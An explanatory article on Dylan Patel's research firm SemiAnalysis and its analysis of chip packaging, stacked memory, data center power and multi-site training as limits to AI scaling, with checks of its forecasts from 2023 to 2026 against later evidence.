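# Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis on chip manufacturing, packaging and power as limits to AI scaling

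## SemiAnalysis and the supply chain it measures

How fast companies can add computing power for AI depends on how fast chipmakers produce processors and memory, packaging plants join the two, builders put up data centers, and power suppliers provide electricity. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that tries to measure each part of this supply chain and forecast how much AI computing capacity the world can build. Since 2023 its analysts have argued that one input at a time limits the total, and that the limiting input keeps changing.

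Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis in 2020 and is its chief executive and chief analyst, according to the firm's biography of him, *Dylan Patel*. Before that, he spent two years as a quantitative analyst at a small financial-risk firm, he told the venture capital firm Sequoia in the interview *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x* (2026).

SemiAnalysis began as a blog and now employs about 90 people, including many engineers and many former hedge fund staff. The public knows the firm mainly through its newsletter, which SemiAnalysis says has more than 318,000 subscribers. Most read for free, and a minority pay $500 a year for full access, according to Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026). Longport also reported that the firm expected revenue above $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and that subscriptions bring in only a fraction of it. (Patel would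 not confirm the $100 million figure when Sequoia's interviewers raised it.) The larger sums come from consulting, research written for stock investors, and what the firm calls industry models, which are detailed forecasts of data centers, accelerators (chips built for AI calculation), memory and power. It sells these models to institutions separately from the newsletter.

### How the firm makes its estimates

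Companies rarely publish how many accelerators they buy or where they install them, so SemiAnalysis relies on indirect evidence. It tracks more than 4,000 data centers using property records, electricity usage, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images, and it is training an image-recognition network to review the satellite images more often. Its *Energy Model* lists every disclosed order for on-site power equipment at US data centers, with the manufacturer, megawatts and delivery date, and compares the orders with how much each manufacturer can produce.

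There is less public evidence about chips, so the firm relies more on people. Its analysts interview suppliers and customers, and a laboratory takes finished chips apart. Patel told Sequoia that for several years he went to more than 40 trade conferences a year, where he asked which companies supplied which others and roughly what a given chemical cost. Analysts call this a channel check. In *AI Capacity Constraints*, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) relied on such checks to judge that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix would stay ahead of its rivals in the stacked memory that accelerators use.

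The firm then compares the electrical capacity data centers will need with the capacity they will have. It estimates the need by multiplying the number of accelerators it expects manufacturers to ship by the power each one draws, and it takes the available capacity from its building-by-building survey. If the need is larger, a shortage may be coming or one of the two estimates may be wrong, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which.

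SemiAnalysis's accounts vary in how much interpretation they add to the data. Dylan Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that he had watched planned production of Google's TPU accelerator rise several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025. He concluded that much of the increase was for the AI company Anthropic, whose staff had negotiated a purchase before Google's executives understood how scarce the chips would become. But he called this "the narrative I've spun myself" from data on wafer orders and data center contracts. He observed the rise in orders in private data, but his account of what Google's executives understood is an informed guess.

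### Who pays, and what outsiders can check

In the same interview, Patel said about 60 percent of the business was with industry (AI labs, cloud companies, data center operators and chip firms) and about 40 percent with hedge funds. Both groups pay for numbers that other people don't have, so the numbers are hard for anyone else to check.

In the free part of the 2023 report, which is typical, Patel and his co-authors explain which components are short and why. Only subscribers can see the estimates of each customer's demand, and the one public chart of customers carries a note that it is not to scale. Readers without a subscription can therefore check the direction of the claim against later events, but not its size. Revisions make the forecasts even harder to check. On November 13, 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of accelerator spending for 2028 to 2030 by 28 to 41 percent, eleven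 days after the previous release. Only clients receive the model, so this account comes from a third-party newsletter, 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*. Without an archive of past releases, outsiders cannot properly score the firm's record, and people are more likely to remember the forecasts that came true.

Clients do some checking of their own, since a cloud company knows what it has ordered. Patel said that nearly all his clients tell him his numbers are too high, and that some keep saying so for six months or a year before they agree with him. This is some evidence that his numbers are accurate, but it comes from his own account of disputes that ended in his favor.

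Serving hedge funds gives SemiAnalysis a different incentive. A fund makes money on what the market has not yet noticed, and Patel described the aim as finding whatever is most constrained and furthest outside expectations. An analyst with such clients has a reason to look for the next shortage and less reason to write that supply looks adequate. Since June 2026, the firm has also been tied directly to two exchange-traded funds. Tema ETFs' *Tema Launches Memory ETF (DISK) and Photonics & Optical ETF (LAZR)* (2026) describes them as launched "in partnership with SemiAnalysis" and holding shares in companies that supply what it calls critical AI bottlenecks. One of the funds is devoted to memory, so the firm's forecasts of a memory shortage now bear on a product that carries its name.

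Some evidence suggests that SemiAnalysis can be independent of the companies it covers. According to The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026), Patel said that Nvidia, the largest accelerator company, once briefly barred him from its events after he published material from an upcoming conference. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive praised Patel on stage, and several days later Patel published a pessimistic note on the company's Rubin chips. The firm's performance benchmark, InferenceX, runs on more than $50 million of donated hardware, some of it from chip and cloud companies, but its results and settings are public and anyone can rerun the tests. Readers can't check the supply forecasts this way, so it is sensible to treat them as informed estimates by an interested party, and to give them more weight where a company's later accounts or deliveries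 support them.

### One accelerator, from wafer to electricity

Nvidia's H100, which AI companies were scrambling to buy in 2023, is a useful example of the supply chain because Patel and colleagues described the chip part by part.

Nvidia's H100 processor starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips that other firms design, makes the processor in Tainan on a customized process, at the plant that also runs its 5-nanometer generation, N5. The machine that prints the circuit patterns can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, at a time. The H100's die, the single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, covers 814 square millimeters, so Nvidia was already close to the largest chip anyone can print in one piece.

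The memory comes from other factories. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a vertical stack of ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM. In the H100's generation, each stack holds 16 gigabytes. It has eight layers on top of a control chip, with wires running straight down through the silicon. The package has six positions for stacks around the processor. The 80-gigabyte H100 uses five, and a blank piece of silicon fills the sixth to keep the package rigid.

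The processor and memory then have to be joined by more and shorter connections than an ordinary circuit board can provide. TSMC does this with a method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the processor and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon about a tenth of a millimeter thick that carries the wiring between them. The interposer is larger than the area the printing machine can expose at once, so TSMC stitches several exposures together. Larger interposers also crack more easily.

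The substrate is a layered board under the interposer that connects the package to the server's main circuit board. In *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, a report on an October 2026 industry panel, Li Jia reports that Patel named substrates as one of the most serious current constraints because the Japanese suppliers have been cautious about expanding.

An H100 server holds eight of these packages, which exchange data with one another at terabytes a second. Data center operators install the servers in halls and measure each hall's size by its critical IT power, which is the power left for computing equipment after cooling and losses. Patel's rule of thumb is that AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimeter of die. By that rule, an H100 draws a little under a kilowatt, and a forecast of silicon area converts fairly directly into a forecast of electricity demand.

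### Why accelerators need stacked memory

HBM is costly and hard to make, but accelerators use it because they need high bandwidth, the amount of data that crosses into the chip each second. When a language model produces text, the processor repeatedly fetches the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the KV cache (intermediate results for the text so far) from memory. If the data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. All of this data has to cross at the chip's edge.

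Patel compared what two kinds of memory can deliver through the same stretch of edge. A stack of HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, takes up 11 to 13 millimeters. It has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 bits × 10 billion transfers per second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second

DDR5, the memory in ordinary computers, fits only 64 lines into that space, or 128 on a generous reading, at up to about 8 billion transfers a second. By the same calculation, that gives 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, between a fortieth and a twentieth of HBM4's bandwidth. Reading 64 gigabytes of weights through that stretch of edge would take half a second to a second with DDR5, compared with about a fortieth of a second with HBM4. The designer can't simply add more DDR5 because the die has limited edge space. Memory usually occupies two sides, and links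 to other chips occupy the other two.

On the October panel that Li reported, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, said that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as the same capacity of DDR5. Patel puts the figure at four. Each gigabyte of HBM in an accelerator therefore displaces three or four gigabytes that could have gone into phones and laptops.

Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why AI agents, which increasingly work for hours without anyone watching, shouldn't run slowly on cheap memory that provides four times the capacity from each wafer. Dylan Patel answered that much of the extra capacity would be wasted, because serving more users at once requires a larger KV cache, which takes still longer to read while the costly processor waits. He also thought Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus model four- or fivefold by running it at half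 speed on existing hardware, but doesn't because nobody wants a slow model.

The technical case for HBM seems solid for current accelerator designs. The commercial case is weaker because it depends on today's customers being willing to pay for speed, which could change for some kinds of work. Patel himself gave Sequoia the example of a customer with a pile of documents who doesn't care if the job takes all night. He expects hardware to become more varied as such uses grow.

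### What a bottleneck is

Since an accelerator is no use without its memory, its package or its electricity, the supply of finished, running accelerators obeys a simple rule. Let Sᵢ be the supply of input i over some period and aᵢ the amount of it that one accelerator needs. Then

output = the minimum, over all inputs i, of Sᵢ ÷ aᵢ

The bottleneck is the input with the smallest quotient. Here is an invented month of production for an accelerator with five memory stacks:

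| Input | Monthly supply | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| HBM stacks | 400,000 | 5 | 80,000 |
| New data center power | 70 megawatts | 1 kilowatt | 70,000 |
| Packaging capacity | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |

Output is 50,000, and half the processor dies go into storage. If the packaging company then doubles its capacity, output rises only to 70,000, because electricity runs out. Someone who looked only at packaging would have forecast 100,000. If the data center builders add another 50 megawatts, output rises to 80,000, where memory becomes the limit. Each round of investment adds less output than its backers hoped.

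The rule assumes fixed amounts of each input, which is true only for a given design. Engineers can sometimes trade one input for another. Patel estimated that doubling the power through each square millimeter of chip might yield 20 percent more performance from the same silicon, though it would require more elaborate cooling. That trade is very worthwhile if wafers are scarce, but not if electricity is.

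How long a bottleneck lasts depends largely on how much capacity other industries have stopped using. In 2023, weak sales of phones and computers had left TSMC's N5 lines less than 70 percent busy, so Nvidia had no trouble getting more processors made. CoWoS and HBM production already served mostly AI customers, so there was no idle capacity to take over, and both ran short.

Once the slack is gone, lead time matters most, meaning the delay between ordering new capacity and using it. Patel estimates that a data center takes less than a year to build, with Amazon finishing some in eight months, and that a chip factory takes two to three years. If demand keeps growing, the parts of the supply chain that expand quickly catch up, and the slow ones limit growth. Patel therefore expects the machines that print the finest chip patterns to become the lasting limit by 2028 or 2029.

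The argument also assumes that suppliers underestimate demand, because a three-year lead time causes no delay if the supplier ordered enough capacity three years ago. Patel thinks the chip industry has underestimated demand repeatedly. By his account, suppliers tell him that his forecasts are far too high, concede at the end of the year that he was right, and then tell him that next year's are too high as well.

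## 2023: packaging, stacked memory and the GPU-rich

In the summer of 2023, AI companies could not get enough H100s even though TSMC had spare capacity to make the processors. Patel and colleagues explained in *AI Capacity Constraints*, published that July, that packaging plants could not keep up. With TSMC's N5 lines partly idle, Nvidia had ordered H100 processors well before they could be packaged and was leaving them in a die bank, a store of almost finished wafers that TSMC keeps on its own books until the customer wants them. The arrangement kept TSMC's factory busier, and Nvidia got a slightly better price without having to show investors a large inventory.

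Shortages of HBM and CoWoS packaging held up the wafers. According to SemiAnalysis, AI orders had already taken up the last spare capacity for both in the first quarter of 2023. SK Hynix made over 95 percent of HBM3, the version in most H100s, and only TSMC did this kind of packaging in high volume. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a customer had called in the previous two days asking for much more packaging capacity, "especially in the CoWoS".

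Three weeks later, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) described the packaging process step by step in *AI Expansion*. TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer, which will become the interposers. It etches deep holes into the wafer, fills them with copper and adds layers of wiring on top. Machines place tested processors and memory stacks on the wafer, bake it to fix the solder, fill the gaps with resin, and grind down the back until the copper shows through. The factory then cuts the wafer into packages and attaches each one to its substrate. Independent packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor had done similar work, but they had to buy the interposer from a chip factory. TSMC could borrow some equipment from its packaging lines for smartphone chips, but only for some steps.

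In June 2023, TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, with enough floor space for perhaps a million wafers a year across its packaging methods. The plant was far from fully equipped, and TSMC was placing rush orders for machines to fill it. Buildings are usually the slow part of an expansion, and this one was already built, so the packaging bottleneck could ease faster than a shortage of chip factories would.

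### Checking the 2023 forecasts

Patel and colleagues first expected the H100 to remain sold out until the first quarter of 2024, then wrote in the follow-up that GPU shortages would last through the second quarter. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in May 2024 that H100 supply had improved, but that the company was still short of the newer H200 and expected demand for it and for Blackwell to exceed supply well into 2025. The second forecast was about right for the H100 but much too early for GPUs in general, because the shortage passed to the H100's successors, which need the same kind of packaging.

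The July report also had Nvidia building up to more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. Nvidia does not publish unit sales, but packaging capacity allows a rough check. An H100 interposer has to hold the processor and six memory positions, so assume that it covers about 1,700 square millimeters and that about 30 fit on a round wafer 300 millimeters across:

400,000 packages ÷ 30 per wafer ÷ 3 months ≈ 4,400 wafers a month

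At the end of 2023, TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month, according to estimates that the research organization Epoch AI collected. Nvidia would have needed about a third of that, which seems quite attainable for the largest buyer. The calculation doesn't show whether Nvidia shipped that many.

Patel and colleagues were less accurate about Micron, the American memory maker. A Micron executive had promised volume production of HBM3E, the next version of HBM, in early 2024, and eventually a larger share of the HBM market than Micron has of ordinary memory. They found this hard to believe because Micron was still struggling to make the best grade of HBM2E, which SK Hynix had been mass-producing since 2020. In February 2024, Micron announced that it had begun volume production of HBM3E for Nvidia's H200. It had skipped a generation, and its trouble with HBM2E was a poor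 predictor of how it would do with HBM3E. Their broader view of Micron as the weakest of the three HBM makers has held up better, since SemiAnalysis again placed it behind SK Hynix and Samsung in HBM4 in March 2026.

### How the packaging limit eased

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity either, so Epoch AI used year-end estimates from SemiWiki and TrendForce, which follow the chip industry:

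| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

CoWoS packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, but Epoch AI estimated that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon still used more than 90 percent of it in 2025. By its estimate, they also used more than 90 percent of HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers (those of the 3- to 5-nanometer generations). Epoch inferred the number of accelerators mainly from company revenues, then used each chip's size and expected defect rate to convert that number into wafers and memory. It also accounted for processors being made about 16 weeks, and packaged about 8 weeks, before the finished accelerator ships.

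Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits on accelerator production in 2025. The packaging figure supports this well, because Epoch AI compared it with TSMC's estimated capacity and little was left over. The HBM figure is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI compared AI purchases with the dollar size of the HBM market. If hardly anyone else buys HBM, AI purchases would make up more than 90 percent of that market even if HBM makers had idle factories. The 12 percent figure for processors also needs care, because it averages several process generations while the main accelerator families were about to converge on one of them, N3.

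By March 2026, CoWoS was "tight but easing", according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), partly because customers had alternatives. TSMC's packaging work could go to ASE and Amkor, and Nvidia had used Amkor for H200s meant for China. Amazon and Google were adopting Intel's EMIB for some of their accelerators. EMIB connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it does not need one large interposer.

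Packaging stopped being the tightest limit on accelerator production partly because packaging capacity had grown, but also because N3 wafers had become scarce enough to be a tighter one. TSMC saw no point in building packaging lines for processors it could not make.

### The GPU-rich and the GPU-poor

*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) divided the field into two groups by access to computing power during the accelerator shortage. The first was a handful of firms with more than 20,000 H100s or A100s (the H100's predecessor), where a single researcher could use hundreds or thousands of chips for a side project. The article listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta as having the most computing power per researcher, and described everyone outside the first group as "GPU-poor". The 20,000-chip threshold is about the size of the cluster on which, by SemiAnalysis's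 estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4, so a company below it could not have repeated that training run in the same time on the same kind of chip.

Patel and Nishball counted some of the best-known names in AI among the GPU-poor, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets; Together, which runs open models for customers; and Databricks, which had just paid $1.3 billion for the model developer MosaicML. They argued that these firms had excellent researchers but only thousands of H100s on the way, and that Nvidia, which supplied almost all their computing power, was also competing with them through its own cloud service. They expected European startups and government supercomputers to fall behind as well.

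Patel and Nishball were harsher about how the GPU-poor spent their time. They wrote that many researchers were struggling to fine-tune models (train finished models further) on GPUs with too little memory. Others used the output of large models to train small ones, then ranked them on leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. Most still worked with dense models, which use every weight for every word, because Meta had given one away. The leading labs had moved to mixture-of-experts models, which cost less to run because they use only some of their weights for each word. Patel and Nishball expected the world to have more than 3.5 million H100s by the end of 2024, and thought little of this work would matter commercially then.

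They did think small teams could do useful work, and recommended better tests, mixture-of-experts designs, and clean training datasets of more than 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read). Without such efforts, they wrote, open-source developers had no way to compete with the large companies.

### The forecast for Google

Patel and Nishball thought Google had the most computing power of all, mainly because of its own TPU chips. They forecast that Google would exceed GPT-4's training compute by a factor of five by the end of 2023, and saw a clear path to a factor of twenty by the end of 2024.

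SemiAnalysis's later figures cast doubt on the first of these numbers. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put GPT-4's training at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so five times as much would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶. They wrote that Google had trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, with computing power "of similar magnitude or even higher". That allows for a modest lead over GPT-4, but they also wrote that nobody had yet managed a massive increase in the compute for a single model, which is hard to reconcile with a fivefold jump six months earlier.

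The 2023 forecast likely missed in part because it relied on how many chips Google was adding. A training run generally needs its chips close together so they can exchange data quickly, and by June 2024 Patel and Nishball were describing data center space and power as heavy constraints on the largest clusters. They estimated that 100,000 H100s could deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 100 days. At that rate, the cluster would take about 72 days to deliver twenty times GPT-4's compute, and several labs were still racing to build one that large.

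The original forecast for the end of 2024 is in some doubt. Lifeboat's *Google Gemini Eats The World*, a repost of the opening paragraphs, has "100x", while the copies on SemiAnalysis's own sites have "20x". SemiAnalysis may have revised the number after publication, or the repost may contain an error. There isn't enough evidence to tell without a copy of SemiAnalysis's page from August 2023. The difference is large, since a hundredfold increase would have kept the same 100,000 H100s busy for almost a year.

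### How the GPU-poor thesis looks in late 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have stayed fairly close to closed models, though they should have fallen steadily further behind if computing power decided everything. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

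SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. OpenAI's o1-preview kept its lead for 8.5 months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 for 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis saw a pattern of catch-up time halving with each era. Three eras are not many to base a trend on, and the result depends on the choice of starting model. Starting the latest era with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead would have given a catch-up time of six months.

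These measurements may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test. Cloutier and colleagues said that SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 to Kimi K3, although Kimi scored higher on their tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it relied on private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also contained different and harder tasks, so the private questions or answers may explain only part of the increase.

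Also, not every open model is a success for the GPU-poor. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment, and Meta, whose Llama models were the leading American open models for some time, was on the 2023 list of the GPU-rich. Moonshot is harder to place. According to the US government, the company bought Nvidia Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that it dropped a plan to use more Blackwells in Indonesia in November 2026, after the United States announced a rule against such remote access. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 5,700 chips for a year. These facts show that Moonshot had access to very good chips, but not that it had the equivalent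 of 20,000 H100s.

Moonshot clearly had too few chips to serve its customers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its capacity. But Moonshot planned to release the weights, so other companies could run the model on their own hardware. Patel and Nishball had not allowed for this in 2023, when they expected firms such as Together to win little business from large companies. By August 2026 Fireworks, which is in much the same business as Together, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

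The thesis holds up best as a claim about who can train a leading model, since that still takes far more computing power than most startups and academics have. It was too pessimistic about what companies can do with models that others have trained. Its technical advice was good. DeepSeek V3, the open model that roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, used a mixture-of-experts design, and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens.

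Chips alone did not keep a company at the front. Inflection was on the GPU-rich list in August 2023, and seven months later Microsoft hired away its chief executive and most of its staff. SemiAnalysis later saw the same problem at Google. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (August 2026) wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and that its chance of matching the best models again had fallen to zero. They blamed slow, timid management and a lack of conviction, and noted that Google was selling Anthropic more than 20 percent of the TPUs it would ship through the end of 2027.

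Google was back in first place within twelve weeks, at least on one widely used index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) dates from October 28, when only selected users had access to the model. By November 17, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had both passed it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two days later, Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon ranked third.

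SemiAnalysis did not fully accept that ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used the firm's own benchmark of economically valuable work, called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". That dispute over the model's quality is reasonable, but a company with no chance of catching up should not have been able to lead the index. The August forecast probably gave too little weight to Google's computing power, which SemiAnalysis had stressed in 2023. That computing power makes it easier to try again after a disappointing model.

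## 2024 to 2026: data centers, electricity and training across sites

In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, published by SemiAnalysis in March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) argued that AI companies were running out of data center capacity for their accelerators. They wrote that this was heavily limiting the AI buildout, which their subtitle described as "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips". The shortage hurt training most, because a training run needs its chips close together.

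Many existing data centers were also poorly suited to AI servers. An H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts, while most data centers that rented out space could supply only about 12 kilowatts per rack. Operators sometimes left rack space empty to use its share of the power elsewhere. Meta stopped work on several planned data centers to redesign them for AI.

SemiAnalysis itself said chips were still scarce. Elon Musk said that the AI computing power coming online was growing tenfold every six months. Patel and his co-authors answered that total capacity was growing 50 to 60 percent a quarter, or about 2.3- to 2.6-fold every six months, because CoWoS and HBM production could not grow fast enough to support a higher rate. Their claim about data centers was therefore partly a forecast of what would happen as chip supply improved during 2024.

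### From chips to megawatts

To show how much electricity a large cluster needs, Patel and his co-authors took the example of 20,480 H100s. The chip itself draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server's other parts adds about 575. Storage, management servers and network switches bring the total to 1,389 watts per GPU:

20,480 GPUs × 1,389 watts ≈ 28.4 megawatts of critical IT power

The operator has to build or rent that much capacity. The equipment rarely runs at its maximum, so they assumed an average draw of 80 percent, then multiplied by 1.25 to cover cooling and electrical losses:

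28.4 megawatts × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours ≈ 249,000 megawatt-hours a year

At the average US price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $20.7 million a year, or about 11.5 cents per GPU per hour.

On these assumptions, the two adjustments cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so each gigawatt of critical IT power corresponds to about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity use a year. Gigawatts measure how much power a data center can draw at one moment, and terawatt-hours measure how much electricity it uses over time.

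The International Energy Agency (IEA) had suggested in early 2024 that AI data centers would use 90 terawatt-hours in 2026, which by this conversion would take about 10 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expected AI to pass 10 gigawatts by early 2025. SemiAnalysis was probably right, since Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the installed power of Nvidia's AI chips alone at roughly 10 gigawatts by the end of 2024.

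SemiAnalysis also forecast that world demand for critical IT power from all computing would rise from 49 gigawatts in 2023 to 96 gigawatts in 2026, of which AI would use about 40. It expected data centers to use 4.5 percent of the electricity generated worldwide by 2030.

The IEA's more recent figures are lower. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3 percent of world demand, up from 485 in 2025. In November 2026 the agency raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A share of 4.5 percent would be roughly 1,400 terawatt-hours, about 40 percent above the IEA's latest projection.

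The capacity forecast for 2026 is harder to check. At 8.8 terawatt-hours per gigawatt, 96 gigawatts would use about 840 terawatt-hours a year. Data center consumption grew 17 percent in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and another year of growth at that rate would bring it to only about 570 terawatt-hours. SemiAnalysis may have forecast too much capacity. But more than half of the 96 gigawatts was for ordinary computing, and ordinary servers run further below their rated power than AI servers do, so 96 gigawatts would use less than 840 terawatt-hours.

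### Splitting a training run

If no single site has enough electricity, a company can try to spread one training run over several. In September 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros reported in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all planning to do this. Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centers, and was expanding four campuses within about 50 miles of one another in Iowa and Nebraska.

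Distance is a problem because labs train most large models synchronously. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, processes a different part of the data and calculates a gradient, a list of how much to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change before starting the next step. This keeps the copies identical, but every group has to wait for the slowest one.

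A signal in optical fiber takes 43.2 milliseconds to travel from the US east coast to the west coast and back, and network equipment adds to the delay. Patel and his co-authors thought this would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training. They cited Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup S from using N chips when only a share p of the work can run in parallel:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

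If 1 percent of the work can't run in parallel, 5,000 chips are about 98 times as fast as one, and doubling to 10,000 raises that only to about 99 times. No number of chips can be more than 100 times as fast. But Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, assumes a job of fixed size. Labs with more chips usually train larger models on more data, so each chip has more to do between exchanges with other chips and spends a smaller share of its time waiting.

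Even within one building, a single chip running 10 percent slow delays the whole training run by 10 percent. At ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, utilization (the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful work) fell from 40 to 30 percent as one chip after another slowed down. It recovered after engineers removed those chips and restarted the run from a saved copy. In a cluster of a million GPUs, losing a quarter of the useful work is equivalent to leaving 250,000 GPUs idle, equipment that SemiAnalysis valued at more than $10 billion.

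One remedy is to average gradients hierarchically, with frequent exchanges between buildings on one campus, less frequent ones between campuses in the same region, and the least frequent between distant regions. The sites don't need to be the same size. A campus with 75,000 GPUs can process three-quarters as much data per step as one with 100,000, and its results count for less in the average.

Asynchronous training removes the need for copies of a model to wait for one another. Each copy trains by itself for a few steps, then sends its changes to a central server and gets the current weights. By the time one copy sends its changes, others may have changed the weights it started from. Google used a version of this method in 2012, but labs went back to synchronous training because newer models did not learn reliably with the asynchronous method. Patel and his co-authors expected OpenAI to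 solve this problem, but they gave no experimental results for a model of that size.

### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

In 2025, Epoch AI studied whether developers could train a model synchronously across data centers spread over much of the eastern United States. Its hypothetical design places data centers near 23 gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects the data centers with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The plants would together supply over 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million Nvidia Blackwell GPUs.

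The model in this design has 72 trillion parameters, or weights, and each step takes about five seconds. At two bytes per weight, the sites have to pass on 1,152 trillion bits after every step. Epoch AI assumed links of 6,000 trillion bits a second:

1,152 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.19 seconds to send the gradients
4,800 kilometers × 5 microseconds per kilometer ≈ 0.02 seconds of travel time

The exchange would lengthen each step by less than 5 percent, even if all calculation paused while it took place. Most of the delay comes from the volume of data, and a company can shorten that part by laying more fiber. SemiAnalysis had expected the lasting limit to be the time light takes to travel between sites. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

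The result depends on how much data the model can usefully process in each step. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolating from published research, while DeepSeek V3 used at most 63 million. With DeepSeek's figure, a step on the same cluster would last about 0.28 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would nearly double the training time. Companies would then need the less frequent exchanges that SemiAnalysis described.

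Even so, Epoch AI expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they turned to distant ones, because one site is simpler to run. (Elsewhere in the same article it put the likely size of single sites at "up to a gigawatt".) By late 2026, companies had mostly followed that order. The largest operating AI data center in September was xAI's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*

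There is less public evidence of training over long distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, and Microsoft announced a network for training across its regions. None of these shows that a leading model was trained in one run across the country. Developers may need such runs less than they expected in 2024, because more of their computing now goes into generating training data and letting models practice tasks. Separate sites can do much of that work without constantly exchanging data.

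### How Patel's view of power changed

In October 2024, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that data centers would be a bigger constraint than chips in both 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM held back accelerator production in 2025. The two claims are compatible, because a company can have trouble finding one site for 100,000 accelerators even when accelerators are scarce worldwide.

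Patel already thought that electricity was scarce in particular places rather than across the United States. Data centers used only 4 to 5 percent of the country's power, but a company that wanted a gigawatt in one place needed substations and transformers from manufacturers that had seen little growth for years. He expected those manufacturers to expand within six months to three years of getting the orders.

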